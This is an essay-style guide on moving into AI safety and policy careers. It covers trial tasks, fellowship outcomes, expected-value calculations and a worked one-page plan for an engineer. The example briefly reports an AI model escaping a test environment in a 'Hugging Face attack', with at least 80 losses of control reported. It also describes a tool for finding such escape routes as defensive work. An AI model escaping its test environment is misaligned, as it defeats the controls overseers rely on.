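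A test has to resemble the job. MATS used a timed coding test to help choose its fellows, and in three cohorts people with high scores were more likely to get in. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of their work (MATS, 2026). Adding the rest of the application improves the prediction only a little. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of about 60 fellows each. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so these figures probably understate how well an application separates strong candidates from weak ones.

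Past work of the same kind seems to be a better clue. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that applications predicted moderately well who would later publish, and that in recent cohorts applicants' existing publications contributed most to the prediction. The samples were small, and the result is unsurprising because people who have published tend to publish again. Still, someone who wants to write policy memos will learn more from writing one than from passing a course about policy.

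### What a four-week test is worth

Before spending four weeks on a test, it helps to estimate what the answer is worth. Suppose a 29-year-old software engineer expects to stay in his next job for two years. He could work on infrastructure security at a frontier AI company, which he knows he can do and values at 6 units of impact a year. Or he could build tests for dangerous AI abilities at an independent evaluator. He sees a 40% chance that he would be very good at this and achieve 10 units a year, and a 60% chance that he would achieve only 2. His expected impact at the evaluator is therefore 5.2 units a year, so without more evidence he should choose security.

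A four-week trial of the evaluator's work might change his mind. Suppose the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the work suits him. All the numbers are invented:

| Result of the trial | Chance | Expected value of the evaluator job | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes well | 44% | 7.8 a year | Evaluator |
| Goes badly | 56% | 3.1 a year | Security, at 6 a year |

With the trial, he can expect to achieve 6.8 units a year. The trial takes four of the 104 weeks, so he can expect 13.1 units over two years, compared with 12 if he went straight into security. The gain of 1.1 units equals about nine weeks of security work.

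He would do better to skip the trial if it gave the right answer less than 66% of the time. He should also skip it if he values the security job at 8 or more, because then even a good result wouldn't persuade him to take the other job.

An application is a much shorter test. Pivotal includes what an applicant learns in its formula for deciding whether to apply:

Value of applying = chance of a place × (value of the place − value of the alternative) + value of the information − cost of applying

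In one of Pivotal's examples, a professional has a 10% chance of getting a place worth £17,500 in money and other benefits, and would give up £16,000 of income to take it. Applying takes three hours, valued at £60 an hour. Even after adding the £10 that Pivotal assumes as standard for the information gained, applying has an expected loss of £20. It would break even if the information were worth £30, and someone choosing between two careers might value a detailed assessment at far more than that. But applicants learn so little from a form rejection that £10 may be about right for one.

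### Whether people can learn to fit

A bad trial matters less if people can learn almost anything. The student whose sprint-or-invest calculation favoured staying at university roughly held this view, and thought career advice puts too much weight on natural aptitude. The student admitted that someone who could become almost anything has too many options to compare, and so used timelines to narrow them down.

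Todd uses Jess Whittlestone as an example of someone whose interest followed her skill. She studied philosophy at Oxford and most wanted to continue in philosophy of mind, but she couldn't see how that would have much impact. She tried evidence-based policy, then moved into AI policy and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the subject extremely interesting. If she had tested her interest in the first month, she might have concluded that she should go back to philosophy.

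However, results vary widely even among people who have passed a demanding selection. MATS tracked 42 fellows from one cohort for about two years, and 26 of them had published at least one paper since the programme. A fellow's mentor, project and later opportunities all affect whether they publish, so this is weak evidence of fixed talent. The mentors' ratings don't settle the question either, because their scores for separate qualities, such as research skill and knowledge of AI safety, mostly rise and fall together. This suggests that a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects all the scores.

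*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how its writer worked as a software developer for about five years and never felt more than adequate. On a policy master's course, they were one of the strongest students in anything quantitative, and the university asked them to help teach statistics. They had studied some mathematics in between, but they were also competing with different people.

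Fit therefore depends on how someone compares with other people and on when the work is needed. An engineer who needs four years to become a good policy writer is a poor fit for work on a decision due in 2028, however good he might eventually be. A trial can measure how fast he is improving as well as how good he is now. He does similar tasks in the first and last weeks, then asks someone who knows the work to compare them without being told which came first.

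The spread of ability among applicants also affects whether a long shot is worth taking. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* compares two pools of applicants. In the first, the best people are only moderately better than the rest (an exponential distribution), and the average successful applicant adds the same amount however many others apply. In the second, a few people are far better than everyone else (a Fréchet distribution), so someone who beats a larger crowd is more likely to be one of them. If the number of applicants quadruples while the number of jobs stays the same, the value of one more application falls to a quarter in the first pool, but only to half in a fairly extreme version of the second. Nobody has measured which pool is closer to AI safety, so we can't tell whether advisers are encouraging too many people to try.

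### Waiting for sudden openings

Ordinary career planning assumes that impact builds up steadily. An August 2026 essay on policy careers gives the example of someone who earns about 2 "impact points" a year for 30 years or more, and so can accept a few low-impact years early on while collecting credentials. Its author expects the next one to four years to be different. A few short openings might provide most of a person's impact, and nobody can predict when they will come, so on this view a six-year PhD makes little sense.

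The essay compares this with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020. Some of the people who mattered most then had spent years preparing plans that suddenly became important, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The essay advises doing useful policy work now, keeping the contacts and free time to act when an opportunity comes, and planning only a few months ahead. An idea that failed before may also be worth trying again, since a proposal that officials ignored in March 2026 might have interested them in August.

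Someone can follow this advice without giving up steady work. If staying ready takes a fifth of her time, she loses 0.4 points a year at the essay's rate. Suppose an opening is worth 20 points, and being ready raises her chance of using it from 5% to 15%. Then staying ready is worthwhile if the chance of an opening is above 20% a year. To be ready, she would need a finished draft, a few people who would answer her the same day, and an employer who would let her drop everything else for two weeks.

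The comparison with March 2020 makes reacting quickly look somewhat more effective than it was, because far more people remember those who reacted quickly and were right than those who reacted just as quickly and got no answer.

The essay's most encouraging claim is that many people have gone from knowing very little about policy to being leading experts in some niche within 12 months. The author plausibly explains that many of the problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and that a person can read almost everything written about the narrower ones in a few months. But the author names none of these people and doesn't estimate how many others tried.

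### What happened to people who switched

*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who left a software job in 2023, expecting to need years of preparation, and found work in AI policy three months later. The job was to organise a high-level international event for an expert who concentrated on finding the right guests and discussions. The engineer had ignored the advertisement, which asked for an intern with event-planning experience. But the director of CeSIA, an AI safety organisation where the engineer had volunteered, got in touch to suggest the job.

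The event went well, though the engineer found it the hardest work they had ever done and wished they had insisted on a fixed amount of mentoring each week. The case shows that a newcomer can become useful in months. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer can develop expertise that quickly, because the engineer mainly became good at running events.

The postmortem's writer did become knowledgeable about a niche. Their master's thesis was about how states should prepare for an AI crisis, and they regularly sent summaries of safety research to a senior Canadian official. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and for posts at organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. They didn't get a single interview, and a year after their government internship ended they had no energy to continue. They had assumed there would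 be jobs because the need was so obvious, and now call that assumption embarrassing.

This person took the slow route and got a degree first, so the case is as much a warning about credentials as about quick switches. Unlike the graduate, the engineer had someone with a task that needed doing and a reason to trust the engineer with it. Applications alone may not supply either. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a full-time career change in which the writer prioritized applications for about seven months before deciding to do something else.

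People who complete fellowships seem to do much better. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines 647 profiles of alumni of nine fellowships. About 80% were working in AI safety, the same share MATS reports for its own alumni, and 11% went on to another fellowship. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and his sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 30 of the alumni were at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Horizon (2026), which places people in American government offices and think tanks, says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles.

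These programmes choose people who already had good prospects. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants this summer. If 80% of those who receive an offer end up in the field, that is fewer than five in every 100 applicants. Some of the rest will enter the field another way, but the alumni figures don't include them.

The programmes probably also help. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Alumni who had done well were more likely to answer. Even so, much of what respondents valued helped employers find and trust them, which is also what got the event organiser hired.

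A newcomer can therefore reasonably hope to be useful within a year, especially if someone in the field already has work for them. But the evidence is too weak to justify quitting a job on the assumption of being a leading expert by then.

### What to write down

The plan should fit on one page, or the planner won't reread it. Her main path is the work and position she is aiming for. A nearby alternative should use most of the same preparation, so she can switch within weeks. For instance, if she is preparing for a job at an organization that evaluates AI models, she might also apply to a government testing institute. Her fallback must be something she can almost certainly do.

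Todd suggests that people who get no offers either spend a year or two learning a useful skill in any field that teaches it, or help from their existing job by donating, explaining the risks to others or building political support. An adviser at 80,000 Hours recommends spending about a quarter of one's application time on dream jobs, half on the most suitable jobs and the rest on safer jobs that build skills.

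Under each path, she writes the assumptions that would make her drop it if they turned out to be false. "At least two evaluators will hire project managers before April" is much more useful than "AI is important", because she can check the first, and nothing is likely to change her mind about the second by spring.

She then sets a review every three months. Between reviews, she reopens the plan only if something on a short list happens:

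- She loses her job, or someone in her family needs much more of her time or money.
- Somebody else finishes the piece of work she was planning.
- The people she wanted to influence make the decision, or lose the power to make it.
- A forecast she relies on moves by more than two years.

If alarming news isn't on the list, she waits until the next review to consider it. Without that rule, she could have changed her plan every few weeks in the autumn of 2026 and finished nothing.

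When she reviews her plan, she shouldn't switch paths for a tiny improvement. If switching would take up two of the next 24 months in relearning, the new path has to be at least 9% better to make up for the lost time. With estimates this rough, she might switch only if the new path looks at least 25% better.

### Savings, burnout and family

Someone who quits her job to look for another can estimate what each application costs. If she spends $4,000 a month and finds two suitable jobs a month to apply for, each application costs her $2,000 in savings. If a successful switch would be worth $100,000 to her, counting the good she would do, each application needs at least a 2% chance of success to be worth the cost. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* points out that having more savings doesn't change this threshold. More savings let her apply for more jobs, but they don't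 make each application more worthwhile.

A bet can also be worth taking even if it will probably fail. If each application has a 2% chance of success, 12 independent applications over six months have a 78% chance of all failing. The post therefore recommends applying for a few roles before leaving a job, and treating a refused career-transition grant as a reason not to resign. In its example, a failed six-month attempt costs $25,000, which the engineer could have donated instead.

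Keeping the job has drawbacks too. One software engineer tried to work on AI safety in the evenings but had no energy left after the day job. Another person quit their job in 2017 and spent a year teaching themselves machine learning, but got no offers and burnt out. Both would have benefited from setting a date to stop. The 80,000 Hours adviser thinks half an hour a day for several months will take people further than a couple of frantic weekends. That seems right for reading, but half an hour a day is too little for most projects.

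Family obligations can rule out a path, however high its expected value. A parent with six free hours a week would need 27 weeks to complete a 160-hour trial, so she should ask for a 20-hour version. Someone who can't move to Washington can still apply for Horizon's online AI policy accelerator, which runs from September to May and has no minimum experience or education requirement. The program can't sponsor visas, so applicants generally need permission to work in the United States already. People with limits like these should write them at the top of the plan before comparing options. Otherwise they will be tempted to treat a partner's job or a parent's illness as something that enough impact could outweigh.

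### The engineer's plan

The engineer of 29 has $24,000 in savings and spends $4,000 a month, including $500 that he sends to his parents. His partner can't leave their city before the summer, so he considers only remote jobs and jobs nearby. On Saturday 3 October 2026 he writes:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target decision | Whether the people testing a model for dangerous abilities start the test in a given environment |
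| Piece of work | Free software that runs inside the environment, looks for ways out and lists what it finds |
| Main path | Building tests at an independent evaluator |
| Nearby alternative | Infrastructure security at a frontier AI company, with written conditions for leaving |
| Fallback | His present job, with three hours a week on the software and a monthly donation |
| Assumptions | Evaluators have no good tool of this kind, and at least two will hire an engineer without a research degree by April |
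| Tests | Five conversations and a weekend version by 15 November, then four weeks' unpaid leave from 4 January |
| Money | Savings stay above $12,000, and he doesn't resign without a signed offer |
| Review | 30 January, then every three months |
| Early review | A company publishes a similar tool, he loses his job, or a court, regulator or legislature takes up the question of how companies must test their agents |

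He chose the decision because the Hugging Face attack began with an escape from a test environment. Companies and evaluators face the same choice every time they run a dangerous test, so he doesn't have to predict a single date. He can also help in the next two years, where the DIAL distribution puts much of its probability. The project passes the automation filter because he can deliver it quickly. AI will write most of the code, while he decides what counts as a way out of the test environment and persuades people to run the software. Two engineers at an evaluator have told him they would try it if it took less than an hour to set up.

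For the harm check, he asks a security researcher how the software could make things worse. She says a hurried team might take an empty list as proof that the environment is safe. She also warns that a public catalogue of escape routes could end up in the training data of the models it is meant to help contain. He changes the software to report which routes it tried and never declare an environment safe. He also decides to share the detailed routes only with evaluators.

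The January trial is the four-week test that he valued at nine weeks of work. It succeeds if, by 29 January, an engineer at the evaluator has run the software on a real test environment and either closed a gap it found or asked him to add another check. If it succeeds, he will apply to evaluators; otherwise, he will apply for security jobs. The leave will cost him about $4,000, leaving him $20,000, which is $8,000 above his limit.

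### After California's lawsuit

By 15 November he has finished the conversations and the weekend version, which found two of the three gaps a friend had hidden in a practice environment. The next day California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, partly because of how the company tested its models. His list of reasons for an early review includes a court taking up how a company tested its models, so he holds one on Saturday 21 November.

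The lawsuit supports one of his guesses, that escapes are common enough to justify a special tool. OpenAI reported at least 80 losses of control to the state. Some of these may not have been escapes, and he would like to know how many were.

It also creates a second decision he could influence. If the court orders changes to OpenAI's testing, or the two sides settle, somebody will have to write down what a secure test environment is. Software is no use to a lawyer drafting an order, but a ten-page list of checks might be, if it explains how to carry out each one and what a failure looks like. Either product would take most of his four weeks in January. He compares them with invented numbers:

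| Product | Value if somebody uses it | Chance of use before the lawsuit | Chance after | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 30% | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Written checks | 40 | 2% | 10% | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The checks are now ahead, but only if the chance that someone uses them is above 7.5%, and he has no experience with lawsuits. The state may already have better experts than him, and the case could last for years. So he writes to a lawyer who used to work for a state attorney general and to the two engineers at the evaluator, and asks whether anybody involved in such a case would read a document like this. He gives them two weeks to reply. If they think it's unlikely, he will go back to the software.

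He also revises the harm check. A court order could keep a weak list in place for years, and a company that passed every check might stop looking for other gaps, so he adds a requirement that outside engineers also try to escape by methods not on the list.

He leaves the rest of the page alone, including his savings limit, his nearby alternative and the review on 30 January. The written checks are close enough to an evaluator's ordinary work that he will still learn in January whether the job suits him, and the two engineers can try the checks by hand. His only addition is to list a settlement between California and OpenAI as a reason for an early review, because its terms could determine how OpenAI tests its agents before he has written anything.
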